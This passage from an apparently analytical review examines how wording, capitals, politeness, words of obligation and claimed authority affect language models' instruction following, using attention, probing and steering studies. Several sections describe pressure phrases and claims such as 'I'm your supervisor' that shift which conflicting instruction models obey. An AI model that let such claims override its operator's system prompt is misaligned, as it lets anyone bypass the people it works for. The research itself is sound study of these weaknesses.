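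The order of the strategies fits the pragmatic account less well. Urgency is good evidence that the writer wants one task done first, and it works fairly well. But reciprocity ranks highest, and a user's past patience is no evidence that the user prefers bullet points to a paragraph. Mentioning it is a way to pressure the listener. A model can learn from human text that people give in to such pressure without inferring anything about what the writer wants. Researchers could ask people which instruction the writer of each prompt seems to prefer. If reciprocity also ranked highest in their answers, the case for inference would be much stronger.

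Some of the phrases change the content of the instruction, as defined here, as well as its form. "Make this the sole focus right now" restricts the model to one task, so an answer that attempts both tasks breaks the instruction. The hypothetical example also changes the content, because "how would you approach" calls for a description of the method rather than for the task to be done. Claims of status differ from both because they concern who is giving the instruction.

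The main result holds without the doubtful phrases. The 13 strategies, weighted equally, average 45.2 per cent. Leaving out direct overrides lowers that to 44.2, and leaving out claimed status as well lowers it to 42.5, still far above the 26.3 for nonsense. But a few words may account for much of the effect. The examples for reciprocity, override and urgency all contain "now", which suggests that the user has moved on from the earlier instruction. Adding "now" to a weak phrase and removing it from a strong one would show how much it contributes.

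These shifts don't predict how the same phrases would affect a rule that no other instruction directly contradicts. When two instructions contradict each other and nothing else favors either one, the model is about equally likely to follow each, and a Bayesian listener responds most to a hint when the odds are near even. The published error margins also come from resampling the phrases, not the 50 pairs, so they don't show how much the results would change with other tasks.

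Geng and colleagues kept formatting out of their phrases, so their experiment doesn't cover capitals, but the same method could. A tester could put the first instruction of a pair in capitals, then the second, then both. If both are in capitals, neither stands out, and a model that treats capitals as a sign of priority should go back to attempting both tasks.

### Claims of authority and the system prompt

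In an earlier study, *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) also gave six models conflicting instructions, but they compared social cues with the official hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user. Putting one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message did not reliably determine which one the models followed, even when the conflict was only about formatting. Appeals to authority, expertise or consensus influenced the models more than the official roles did.

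Consensus was one of the cues that outweighed the roles in this study, but social proof did no better than nonsense in the later one. Both results can hold, because even a weak cue can outweigh a distinction that barely affects models' behavior. The two studies also used different models and phrases.

This finding counts against a simple version of the pragmatic account. An application controls what goes into the system prompt, while anybody can type "I'm your supervisor", so a listener trying to work out what its principal wants should trust the position of a message more than a claim inside it. The models instead gave more weight to the claim. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models learned patterns of social rank in pre-training, and that these patterns may influence them more than later training does.

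The later study always puts the phrase second, so it is not entirely clear how much of the effect comes from position. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) shows how to separate the effects of wording and position. A small Google model, Gemma 4-e4b, read two short documents that recommended different words, for example "Agile" and "Waterfall", and had to choose one of the words. One document was labelled an official guideline and the other a fresh team update. Fitch measured the preference for "Waterfall" in four versions of each test, combining both orders with both ways of assigning the labels. The update recommended "Waterfall" in two versions, once in first place and once in second, and "Agile" in the other two. Subtracting the average preference in one pair from the average in the other isolates the effect of the label, because the effects of position and any general preference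 for the word "Waterfall" cancel out.

When the label appeared in the sentences as well as the headings, its effect was about four times that of position. The effect of position varied fivefold with small changes in wording. The ratio may not carry over to instructions, because the test used only 13 pairs of words and the documents offered information, not instructions. The four-way design would work just as well for two instructions and a phrase.

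### Politeness and correct answers

Politeness is the most studied aspect of tone, but nearly all the studies measure something other than compliance. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) asked GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8 per cent with very polite prompts ("Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?") to 84.8 per cent with very rude ones ("You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"). That is two more correct answers out of 50. The significance tests compared ten runs on the same questions, so they show that the difference was repeatable on those questions, but they don't show whether it would appear on others.

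The pattern did not hold up when Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran the 50 questions again as part of a larger study. GPT-4o scored 82.2 per cent with very polite prompts, 80.4 with neutral ones and 82.6 with very rude ones. They also tested 570 questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, and added flattery and threats to the tones.

| Model | Neutral (%) | Best tone (%) | Worst tone (%) |
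|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | Neutral, 81.3 | Threatening, 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | Threatening, 90.7 | Neutral, 89.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.4 | Neutral, 82.4 | Threatening, 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | Polite, 73.0 | Flattering, 60.5 |

A threat was the best tone for one model and the worst for two others. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may change how much reasoning a model does before it answers, but they call this explanation speculative. The prompts also differed in length. Neutral questions had no added text, while one flattering introduction had 31 words. Without a control that adds nonsense text of the same length, nobody can tell how much of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's 10-point loss under flattery came from the flattery.

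In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three other models on 1,446 questions from six subjects: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The models tended to do slightly worse with rude prompts. The largest clear drops were about 3 points, for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout on philosophy questions. GPT-4o mini also scored 2 points lower in philosophy with very polite prompts than with neutral ones. But only four of the 54 comparisons were statistically significant, and with no correction for multiple tests, two or three would be expected by chance. When the researchers pooled the subjects, most of the effects disappeared, although Llama 4 Scout still scored about 2 points lower in the humanities with rude prompts.

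The results are somewhat different when whole answers are rated. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 responses from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish, and scored them on eight qualities, including clarity, depth and toxicity. Polite prompts raised the average score by up to 11 per cent, but the best tone depended on the language: courteous or direct in English, deferential in Hindi and assertive in Spanish. Of the five models, Llama was the most sensitive to tone.

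None of this shows whether a model follows a polite rule less strictly than a curt one. Accuracy on a multiple-choice question depends on whether the model knows the answer or can work it out, and the tone of the question doesn't indicate which option is right. A high score for quality doesn't show that an answer satisfies any particular rule either.

The multiple-choice studies did not measure compliance. Their prompts told the model to respond with only the letter of the correct answer and not to explain. A program could have checked how often the model added an explanation or a complaint under each tone, but the papers report only whether the letter was right. The politeness studies therefore offer no evidence on whether the polite wording in the opening example, "Could you please answer in exactly eight words?", makes a model more or less likely to comply.

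### Words of obligation

Replacing "should" with "must" may change the content of a rule, as in the internet standards, or only its tone. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested how much such words affect a model's judgement of whether an obligation exists. They added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences that describe no real duty, then asked the models whether each sentence was *deontic*, meaning that it expresses an obligation.

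GPT-4o answered yes for 2 per cent of these sentences when they had no word of obligation and for 98 per cent when they had one. Averaged over the models, the rate of yes answers was 86 per cent for "must", 83 for "ought to", 79 for "should" and 64 for "have to". The order roughly matches the strength logicians assign to the words, but "should" came close to "must". Negative forms such as "must not" had about the same effect as positive ones.

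The comparison with people is more informative than the raw percentages, because a linguist might well call any sentence with "must" deontic. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), adding "must" to the everyday sentences raised people's ratings from 1.90 to 3.33 and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90. People also took the word as evidence, but they gave more weight to the situation, since advice to carry an umbrella when it rains isn't a duty even if it's phrased with "must".

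Some models answered differently when Park and colleagues asked a stricter question, whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases". GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini then almost always said no for the everyday sentences, with or without a word of obligation. So these models distinguished sentences that sound obligatory from sentences that allow no exceptions. When models were given two positive and two negative examples, the average share of everyday sentences with a word of obligation that they judged to be obligations fell from 88 to 41 per cent. It fell to 28 per cent when they were also asked for reasoning.

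In the part of their study closest to testing strictness, Park and colleagues wrote 110 scenarios in which someone has an obligation but can't fulfil it, and asked models whether the person must still comply. Adding "must" or a similar word to the obligation made little difference, and the direction of the effect was inconsistent. The models therefore seem to have used the word to label a sentence, but not to decide how many exceptions a duty allows. These scenarios tested only judgements about other people's duties. Testing whether "must" makes a model follow its own instructions more strictly would require observing what it does when a rule conflicts with something else the user wants.

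### What developers advise about emphasis

In their prompting guides, the companies that build the models now warn against too much emphasis. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to the system prompt than earlier models did, so prompts that once had to push a model to use its tools may make these models use them too often. Anthropic recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". Its guide covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, but Anthropic asks developers to test any advice that names a model before applying it to another.

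OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends keeping ALWAYS, NEVER, "must" and "only" for true invariants, such as safety rules, required output fields and actions that should never happen. For matters of judgement, such as when to search or ask a question, it recommends decision rules, which state the conditions for each choice. This advice fits the Bayesian listener described earlier, for whom capitals are informative only if the writer uses them selectively. But it also has a simpler justification, which holds whatever the model infers from capitals. A model that follows "ALWAYS search first" literally will search even when it already has the answer, because the writer gave it the wrong instruction.

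Both companies still use emphatic language in their sample prompts. One of Anthropic's includes "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points", and one of OpenAI's begins "You must always start with an intermediary update". The advice seems to be only against overusing such words.

The guides to newer models give less advice on emphasis and more on priorities and reasons. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* has no advice on capitals. It reports that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier models but is also more sensitive to guidance in the files it reads, and may stop early if that guidance is unclear or contradictory. OpenAI suggests stating explicitly that the user's instructions take precedence over those in a *skill*, a reusable file of instructions for a certain kind of task. The prompt then states the priority in its content, so the model has less to infer.

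Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that a short request for brevity works as well as a list of every habit to avoid, and that skills written for older models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, Anthropic reports that it removed over 80 per cent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This suggests that much of the old prompt was unnecessary for those tasks, but it doesn't show that the models followed the remaining rules as strictly as before, because an agent can write working code while ignoring a convention.

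Anthropic also prefers a reason to a bare prohibition. Instead of "NEVER use ellipses", it suggests explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and won't know how to pronounce ellipses. The two versions differ in content as well as emphasis. Capitals suggest at most that the writer cares about the rule, but the reason also explains its purpose, which could lead the model to avoid other symbols that are hard to read aloud.

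### Indirect requests

Emphasis can make a model do more than the user wants, and indirect wording can make it do less. According to Anthropic, if a user asks Claude "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?", Claude will sometimes only suggest changes, even if the user wanted it to make them. The direct request "Change this function to improve its performance" avoids the problem.

Claude recognises "can you" as a request here, but takes the verb "suggest" literally. That is a reasonable interpretation, because many people who ask a colleague for suggestions want to see them before anything changes.

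Developers can prompt a model to make changes unless told otherwise or to hold back until the user clearly asks, and Anthropic offers a sample prompt for each. Claude Fable 5 occasionally takes actions nobody requested, so Anthropic suggests telling it to report its assessment and stop when a user describes a problem or asks a question. Because GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask, OpenAI's sample prompt tells it to treat "can you...", "I want to..." and "help me..." as instructions to do the work. The same sentence may lead to an edit in one product and a list of ideas in another, even if both users meant the same thing.

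### Emphasis and hints together

On the pragmatic account, a general ability to infer what the writer wants should help a model notice that "CRITICAL" signals importance and notice when a request for suggestions is really a request for changes. Anthropic's advice describes models that respond strongly to such emphasis but sometimes miss the implied request.

A simpler explanation for both observations is that the models take the words at face value. They would read "You MUST use this tool" as making the tool compulsory, and "suggest" as asking only for a suggestion. Anthropic says that its latest models are trained for precise instruction following, which could well produce this behavior. A human colleague would be more likely to discount the capitals in an old prompt, knowing that developers often add them after a previous assistant ignored a rule. That history is an innocent cause of the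 kind described earlier, but the prompt doesn't mention it, so the model has little reason to suspect it.

However, a model can also answer an indirect request literally after correctly inferring what the user probably wants. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the user wants Claude to edit the code. If Claude only suggests changes, the user has a 60 per cent chance of having to send another message. If Claude makes the changes, the user has a 40 per cent chance of having to find and undo them. If undoing them is three times as much trouble as sending a message, the expected trouble is equivalent to 0.6 messages for suggesting and 1.2 for editing. A listener who cares about the user would therefore suggest changes, even while believing that the user probably wants them made. A literal answer alone doesn't show whether the model missed the hint or noticed it and decided not to act on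 it.

The evidence is also thin, because Anthropic gives no figures for either observation and doesn't say that the same model shows both. The advice on emphasis drops "CRITICAL", "You MUST" and the capitals all at once. So the two observations count against the idea that models read every aspect of form as a person would, but models may still draw some inferences from emphasis.

A better test of emphasis would measure overuse separately from compliance. It could compare a plain rule, such as "Search the web when the question depends on recent events", with the same rule preceded by "CRITICAL: You MUST". Under each version, the model would get 100 questions that clearly depend on recent events, 100 that clearly don't, such as the boiling point of water, and 100 borderline ones. An ordinary compliance rate covers only the first group, where most current models would probably score near 100%.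 If emphasis makes the model treat the rule as more important, it should search more often in the borderline group but still hardly ever in the second. If emphasis just makes the model more likely to use whatever tool the sentence mentions, searches should rise in the second group too. The overuse that Anthropic describes could have either cause, and Anthropic doesn't say in its guide which questions or tasks trigger it.

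## Looking inside the model

Because higher compliance with a capitalised rule fits all three accounts, researchers also need to measure what happens inside the model between the instruction and the answer. Companies seldom give outsiders access to the internals of their strongest models, so the measurements below come from models with public weights, most of them small.

### Attention, probes and steering

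Each layer of the model runs several attention calculations in parallel, called *heads*. A head's attention to a rule is the sum of its weights on the rule's tokens. If, at one position in the text, a head gives the three tokens of "exactly eight words" weights of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, the rule gets 8 per cent of its attention there. A model with 30 layers of 30 heads produces 900 such figures at every position, and the result depends on which of them the researcher averages. Figures from before the model starts its answer describe how it processes the prompt, while figures from the answer show how much it attends to the rule as it writes.

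Attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not what the information is. A *linear probe* can help identify it. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every position, often thousands long, called a *hidden state* (h). A researcher collects hidden states from two known kinds of prompt, such as urgent and relaxed requests, and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for one kind and negative for the other. If the formula also sorts new prompts correctly, the hidden states contain the distinction in an easily readable form.

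A probe may find information that the model doesn't use. It could tell capitalised rules from plain ones in almost any model, because the tokens differ, even if capitals never affected the answers. *Steering* tests whether a direction affects behaviour. The researcher picks a direction v, often the one a probe found, and adds a multiple of it to the hidden state while the model writes. If pushing in the "urgent" direction changes the answers and random pushes of the same size don't, the direction can influence behaviour. Even then, the model may not rely on that direction in ordinary use, and a strong push can create hidden states that no real prompt would produce.

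### What capitals do to attention

*Attention is Case-Sensitive* covers nine text-only models and four that also read images. For the text-only models, the researchers took questions with known answers and changed the case of the correct answer where it appeared in the prompt. They measured the share of last-layer attention that the answer's tokens received before the model wrote anything. They excluded the system prompt and special markers, and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one.

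In Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer got 4.2 per cent of the attention in normal type, 6.3 per cent in capitals and 7.0 per cent in alternating case (lIkE tHiS), averaged over three sets of questions. Capitalising only the first letter of each word made little difference. The other text models without built-in reasoning shifted in the same direction.

Capitals often split a word into more tokens, so total attention to the word can rise without any token getting more. The researchers checked this with short sentences in which changing the case didn't change the number of tokens. Attention to the word still rose, by 0.5 percentage points for capitals and 2.4 for alternating case. Splitting therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, but the part that remains for capitals is small.

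Contrast with the surrounding text matters in some tasks but not in others. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, capitalising only the correct answer raised its share from 3.7 to 5.0 per cent, while capitalising the entire prompt raised it only to 3.9. In a reading comprehension test, capitalising everything raised the answer's share from 2.9 to 5.5 per cent, about as much as capitalising only the answer. Something other than contrast must have caused that rise. One possible explanation is that many of the answers were names, which may split into more tokens than ordinary words do.

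Emphasising one part of the input can reduce attention to another, as the image models show. Each received a picture and a sentence naming an object in it. Capitalising only the object's name reduced attention to the picture by 4 to 23 per cent, depending on the model, although more of the remaining attention went to the pictured object. The dilution account predicts this kind of loss.

### More attention, worse answers

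The table shows that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy does not rise with the attention it gives a piece of text on MMLU-Pro or on ARC, a set of school science questions. Attention alone therefore doesn't determine how well the model uses the text. All figures are percentages.

| Case of the correct answer | MMLU-Pro: attention | MMLU-Pro: accuracy | ARC: attention | ARC: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.7 | 29.6 | 3.4 | 72.7 |
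| Capitals | 2.2 | 44.2 | 4.4 | 83.8 |
| Alternating | 2.7 | 20.4 | 5.3 | 43.6 |

Alternating case drew the most attention and led to the lowest accuracy. The researchers suggest that it distorts the model's representation of the words. In a late layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden states for words in alternating case had a cosine similarity of 0.34 to those for normal type, compared with 0.50 for capitals. (A value of 1 means that two hidden states point in the same direction.) The explanation could also be pragmatic, since people online sometimes use alternating case to mock a statement, and a reader might take it as a sign that the option is wrong.

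The gain from capitals is also hard to interpret, because the capitals marked the right answer. A student who didn't know the subject might choose the capitalised option because they thought the examiner had left a hint. Capitalising a wrong option would show how often a model just follows the capitals. Choosing a capitalised answer is also different from obeying a capitalised instruction, and the study did not test the latter.

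In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 neutral sentences and asked which word had received its "primary focus". The model named the target word 13 per cent of the time when the word was in normal type and 93 per cent of the time when it was in capitals. The researchers conclude that such reports probably reflect the model's internal state. But anybody asked this question would name the odd-looking word, so the answers show only that the model detects the capitals, not that it treats the word as important.

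### Does reasoning reduce the effect?

The researchers found much weaker effects in the two text models that write out their reasoning before answering. Attention to the correct answer rose by at most 0.23 percentage points in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 0.07 in gpt-oss-20B, and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the reasoning phase filters out typographic cues.

The data don't support this explanation. The researchers measured attention before the models began to reason, so the reasoning can't have weakened the shift. These models also gave the answer very little attention even without capitals. On ARC, capitals raised the answer's share of attention from 0.6 to 0.9 per cent in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, proportionally about as large a rise as the one from 6.1 to 8.3 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

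The accuracy figures are even less informative. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 7 per cent on ARC and gpt-oss-20B less than 1 per cent, while random guessing would score about 25. The experiment may have cut the models off before they reached an answer, or failed to recognise the answers they gave. Scores this low would stay flat whatever effect the capitals had on the models.

Reasoning could also affect compliance by putting more text between the rule and the answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested 15 models with and without a request to reason step by step. On IFEval, all but one of the models they compared this way followed fewer instructions when they reasoned. The rate fell from 75.2 to 59.0 per cent for Llama-3-8B but only from 90.6 to 90.2 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

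Li and colleagues also read the answers to see what had changed. Reasoning sometimes helped with requirements such as producing valid JSON or using a rare letter a certain number of times. It hurt when the model planned the content but neglected a simple limit, or when it added an explanation that was meant to help but broke a rule.

To look for a cause of the fall in compliance, they had GPT-4o pick out the words that stated each constraint, then measured how much attention those words got while the model wrote its answer. Attention to the constraints was lower after reasoning, across models, datasets and layers. They suggest this drop in attention may explain part of the fall.

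Some drop in attention to the constraint would happen simply because reasoning adds tokens. Suppose every token gets equal attention, the prompt has 100 tokens, ten of them state the constraint, and the model is 25 tokens into its answer. The constraint then gets 8 per cent of the attention without reasoning and 1.9 per cent after 400 tokens of reasoning. The model may also have restated the constraint in its reasoning, and could draw on that restatement instead. A fairer comparison would use only answers that follow reasoning of similar length, and check whether the model attended less to the constraint in answers that broke it than in answers that followed it.

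### How a prompt fades

Attention to a rule shrinks as the text grows, but a model could still retain the rule's content. Xiang measured this retention by giving a model two different prompts, following both with the same text, and comparing the hidden states along that text. Any difference between the hidden states must come from the prompts.

The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Beyond the first layers of the trained models, α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter when t grows tenfold. This rate hardly depended on the size of the initial change. The difference between two unrelated sentences shrank about as fast as the difference made by changing a single word.

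Changes of wording faded somewhat more slowly than changes of content. In a late layer of Pythia-160m, α was 0.59 for pairs of paraphrases and 0.69 for sentences that differed in one content word. With ten times as much text, about 26 per cent of the difference between paraphrases would remain, compared with 20 per cent of the difference made by a content word. A small model can therefore retain a trace of a prompt's wording for at least as long as a trace of a detail in it. However, the paraphrases may have differed slightly in content too, and a trace in the hidden state need not affect what the model writes.

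Xiang also explains why attention weights can mislead. A model can read the prompt directly, or it can read a later token that has already taken in information from the prompt, which Xiang calls *relay*. In untrained Pythia-160m, relay accounted for 73 to 97 per cent of the late difference beyond the first layer, and measuring attention to the prompt misses all of it. After training, the same measure overstates the prompt's influence, because much of the attention goes to the first token and to separators, which carry no information specific to the prompt. Attention to the prompt correctly predicted the rate of fading only during a short period of training.

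The amount of attention a model gives a rule therefore doesn't show whether the model has kept the rule or is using it. This limits what we can conclude from the measurements by Li and colleagues and from those in the casing study.

Changing the attention gives stronger evidence than measuring it. Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens as the text grew, to offset the dilution. In a late layer of trained Pythia-160m, this lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25. The same boost applied to the opening of the shared text lowered α only to 0.53, so most of the reduction came from attention to the prompt in particular. Boosting the prompt also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 16 per cent. Half the boost lowered α to 0.48 and raised perplexity by 2.6 per cent.

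This kind of boost produced the large rise in French answers described earlier. A bigger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote entirely in French 84 per cent of the time without a boost and 94 to 100 per cent of the time with one. A constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the text. So more attention to the rule helped, but offsetting the gradual dilution of that attention gave no further benefit.

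The boost also raised the share of outputs whose second half talked about the instruction itself, from 19 per cent to between 56 and 69 per cent. Much of this was filler, because the experiment forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. Still, a stricter reading of the rule would not explain the increase, since an assistant who decided that "answer only in French" was a firm rule would write in French rather than discuss the rule. Extra attention seems to make the text of an instruction more influential in every way, including unwanted ones.

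A language rule is also unusually easy for a model to keep following, because French text leads to more French text. After 512 tokens of free writing by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a classifier given only a short stretch of recent output could still identify the prompt's language about 81 per cent of the time, but could no longer detect details of the prompt or how it was phrased. A rule about how to end an answer isn't reinforced by the text before the ending in this way, so its influence may fade more.

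### Reading a writer's purpose

The pragmatic account requires a model to infer something about the writer that the words don't state. Kwon's *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) gives evidence that models can do this. In the test messages, someone shares something they made and wants either recognition or criticism. Both kinds of message end the same way, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only an earlier sentence reveals what the person wants.

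Kwon wrote eight versions of that sentence for each wish and tested the probe on versions it had not seen. A classifier that only counted words got 48 per cent right, no better than guessing. The probe on Qwen2.5-3B got 74 per cent at layer 6 and 100 per cent at layer 24. Probes reached 100 per cent in all six models. Two of these models also encoded the distinction before instruction tuning, so they had learned it from general text.

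In a harder version, the sender never said what they wanted. A birthday present for the sender's mother implied a wish for recognition, and a piece for a portfolio implied a wish for criticism. The probes were right 87 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for counting words. To check that the probe wasn't just detecting warmth, Kwon trained it on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. Accuracy fell to 83 per cent in one model and 63 per cent in another, so the probe detected more than warmth, but its results depended on the context.

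The models did not always act on this information. When the sender wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B held back unrequested feedback only 65 per cent of the time. Steering raised this to 98 per cent, while an explicit instruction raised it to 93. None of 48 random directions of the same size had as strong an effect. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 60 to 95 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B from 57 to 85. The other three models already respected the wish in 82 to 93 per cent of cases, so they had little room to improve.

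A model might infer from capitals that a rule is important and still follow it no more often than without them, so equal compliance in a behavioural test doesn't prove that the model drew no inference. The block-building experiment described earlier showed a similar gap between judgement and action.

Steering could also override explicit requests. When senders asked outright for blunt criticism, pushing Qwen2.5-3B towards recognition cut the share of replies that gave feedback from 77 to 7 per cent. For a different pair of wishes, having a problem heard or having it solved, the probes were right 71 to 86 per cent of the time but steering worked no better than random pushes, so being able to read a purpose from a hidden state does not guarantee that researchers can use it to control behaviour.

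These results concern the purpose of a message and don't show that models represent how strict an instruction is. Suppose two people both want an eight-word criticism of a birdhouse. One has to print it on a small label, and the other just likes short answers. Kwon's probe should give the same reading for both because their purpose is the same, but the first person's limit allows fewer exceptions.

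### Which instruction wins

A conflict between instructions comes closer to testing strictness, because the model can't follow both. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, built 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as JSON and plain prose. They put one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. Eight models followed the system prompt at rates ranging from 10 per cent (Llama-3.1-8B) to 96 per cent.

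A probe of Llama's hidden state just before it replied predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97 per cent accuracy. This was 17 percentage points better than a classifier given only which requirements were in conflict, where each appeared and how the prompt introduced it, which was right 80 per cent of the time. The hidden state added 20 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 16 in gpt-oss-20b.

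Balp-Straffon and colleagues then steered Llama on four of the conflicts. Steering with the average of four probe directions, one from each conflict, raised compliance with the system prompt from 13 to 53 per cent. The direction that best predicted the outcome raised it only to 16 per cent. Some answers counted as compliant did not follow the system prompt. When the prompt required the present tense, one steered answer switched to the future tense and still passed, because the checker mainly looked for verbs in the past tense.

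Predicting which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow isn't the same as detecting how strictly someone meant them, because the outcome also depends on which requirement is easier and which is closer to what the model usually does. If models had one general representation of how binding the system prompt is, a probe trained on one category of conflict should work on others. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on other categories averaged 50 per cent, which is chance, and in gpt-oss-20b it averaged 56 per cent. But accuracy within a category averaged only 68 and 65 per cent respectively, so these probes might have missed a weak general signal.

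The experiment also varied how the system prompt introduced its requirement. One version called the configuration "locked", gave it "absolute priority" over the user and forbade any deviation. Compared with the bare requirement, this version raised compliance by 27 points in gpt-oss-20b and hardly at all in Llama-3.1-8B. The two versions differ in more than form, because the longer one states a priority that the bare one leaves open. The main probes pooled all the versions, so they don't show what this wording changed inside gpt-oss-20b.

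### How the internal evidence bears on the accounts

The attention-dilution account has the most direct causal support, because boosting attention to a rule changed compliance while the wording stayed the same. The casing study supports another part of the account by showing that form can change attention. But together the two studies don't show that form affects compliance by changing attention, since the first didn't change form and the second measured attention to answers instead of instructions. The results for alternating case also show that a model can attend more to text while using it less well.

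Kwon's results make it plausible that models have the ability the pragmatic account requires. If a three-billion-parameter model can infer from a portfolio that someone wants criticism, it could perhaps also infer from capital letters that someone cares about a rule. These experiments didn't test whether models do so, because they didn't measure what a hidden state contains about a rule's importance when only the rule's form changes.

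These studies offer little evidence for or against the familiarity account, because none of them changed the phrasings used in training. The same authority wording had very different effects in gpt-oss-20b and Llama, which fits the idea that training matters, but the two models differ in many other ways.

### A test for strictness

A decisive experiment could combine Kwon's probe with the innocent-cause test. Researchers would train the probe on prompts that state outright how strict a rule is. Some prompts might explain that the printer rejects anything over the limit, and others that the limit is only a habit and can be exceeded to give a complete answer. Both kinds would then give the same rule in plain type. The training prompts should cover many kinds of rule and contain no words in capitals. Before trusting the probe, the researchers should test it on new wordings and new kinds of rule.

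They would then apply the probe to a rule in plain type, in capitals, and in capitals with a note that an export tool had produced the capitals. They would also apply it to the other controls described earlier. The table shows idealised results, with probe scores from 0 (lax) to 1 (strict).

| What capitals do | Plain | Capitals | Capitals with note | Attention to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
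| Support an inference about this writer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | May rise, then falls back with the note |
| Carry a fixed meaning learned from training | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | May rise, and stays up with the note |
| Only attract attention | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Rises, and stays up with the note |
| Only make the phrasing more familiar | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No particular prediction |

The researchers would also need to measure compliance when the rule conflicts with something else the user wants, as in the example of the nine names. The test is useful only if capitalising the rule makes the model follow it more often in these cases, since otherwise there is no effect to explain.

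Even if a probe's strictness score rises with capitals, the model may not act on what the probe measures. Researchers could test this by running the capitalised prompt but resetting the hidden state's position along the strictness direction to its value in the plain run. If the extra compliance disappears, the capitals affect compliance through the model's representation of strictness. If it remains, they must work in some other way.

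A useful second intervention would hold attention to the rule at the level it gets when written plainly. If the extra compliance disappears, the effect passes through attention, but an inference about strictness may still have caused the increase in attention. Determining where the effect began would require the scores with the note.

Finally, steering the model along the strictness direction when it is given a plain rule should have a narrow effect. The model should leave out a planet's name to stay within eight words, but it should not shorten answers that have no limit or start talking about the rule. Random pushes of the same size should not have this effect. If steering shortens every answer, the researchers have probably found a direction for brevity rather than strictness.

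## Deciding which differences of form should count

A model that ignored every difference in form would treat "must" and "should" alike even in a technical standard that defines them differently. So before calling sensitivity to form a fault, a tester has to decide which differences a model ought to ignore.

### A definition

Let f and g be two forms of the same content c, and let k be the context, meaning everything else the model can see, such as the system prompt and earlier messages. The model should behave alike whenever f and g are equally likely given every relevant hypothesis h about what the principal wants:

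P(f | h, c, k) = P(g | h, c, k) for every relevant h

If this holds, seeing one form instead of the other can't change what a Bayesian listener believes about the principal, so the listener has no reason to act differently.

Suppose a company runs its quiz app on two servers, each handling half the traffic. One puts a dash in front of each rule, and the other puts an asterisk. Whether the developer meant the eight-word limit strictly or loosely, the model is equally likely to receive the dash or the asterisk. This pair passes the test, so the model should comply equally often with both versions.

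The selective writer described earlier capitalises 60 per cent of strict rules but only 20 per cent of the others, so the definition doesn't require the model to treat this writer's capitalised and plain rules alike.

When one form is simply rare, "equally likely" needs a broader reading, which is that the odds between the two forms are the same under every hypothesis. If a user leaves caps lock on in 2 per cent of messages, whatever the message, capitals have a probability of 0.02 and ordinary type 0.98 whether the rule is strict or loose, so the capitals are no evidence of strictness.

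A hypothesis is relevant if it bears on the behaviour the tester is measuring. When someone writes the eight-word rule in French, the model should probably answer in French, but the language is not evidence about whether nine words would be acceptable. Likewise, a model might answer an angry user more gently and still keep to the limit just as often.

Even when the form of an instruction carries information, it often shouldn't change what the model does. An eight-word answer about pasta leaves out nothing the user needs, so the model should give one whether or not the rule is in capitals. But the names of the Sun and its planets take nine words, so keeping to the limit means dropping one. If breaking a strict limit is as bad for the user as losing a name when the limit is loose, the model should keep to the limit when it is more likely strict than not. With the selective writer, the probability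 that the limit is strict is 0.75 for a rule in capitals and 0.33 for a plain one, so the model should drop a name in the first case and give all nine in the second. But if the answer goes on a label and the printer rejects long ones, breaking a strict limit might be ten times as bad as losing a name. The model should then keep to the limit whenever the probability that it is strict exceeds one in eleven, which means dropping a name in both cases.

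### Accidents, conventions and disputed cues

Some differences in form are accidents of software or typing. The same rule can reach the model as plain text, markdown or JSON. An export tool may capitalise headings, a word processor may curl quotation marks, and dictation software may drop commas. These differences don't reflect what the writer wants, so a model should ignore them.

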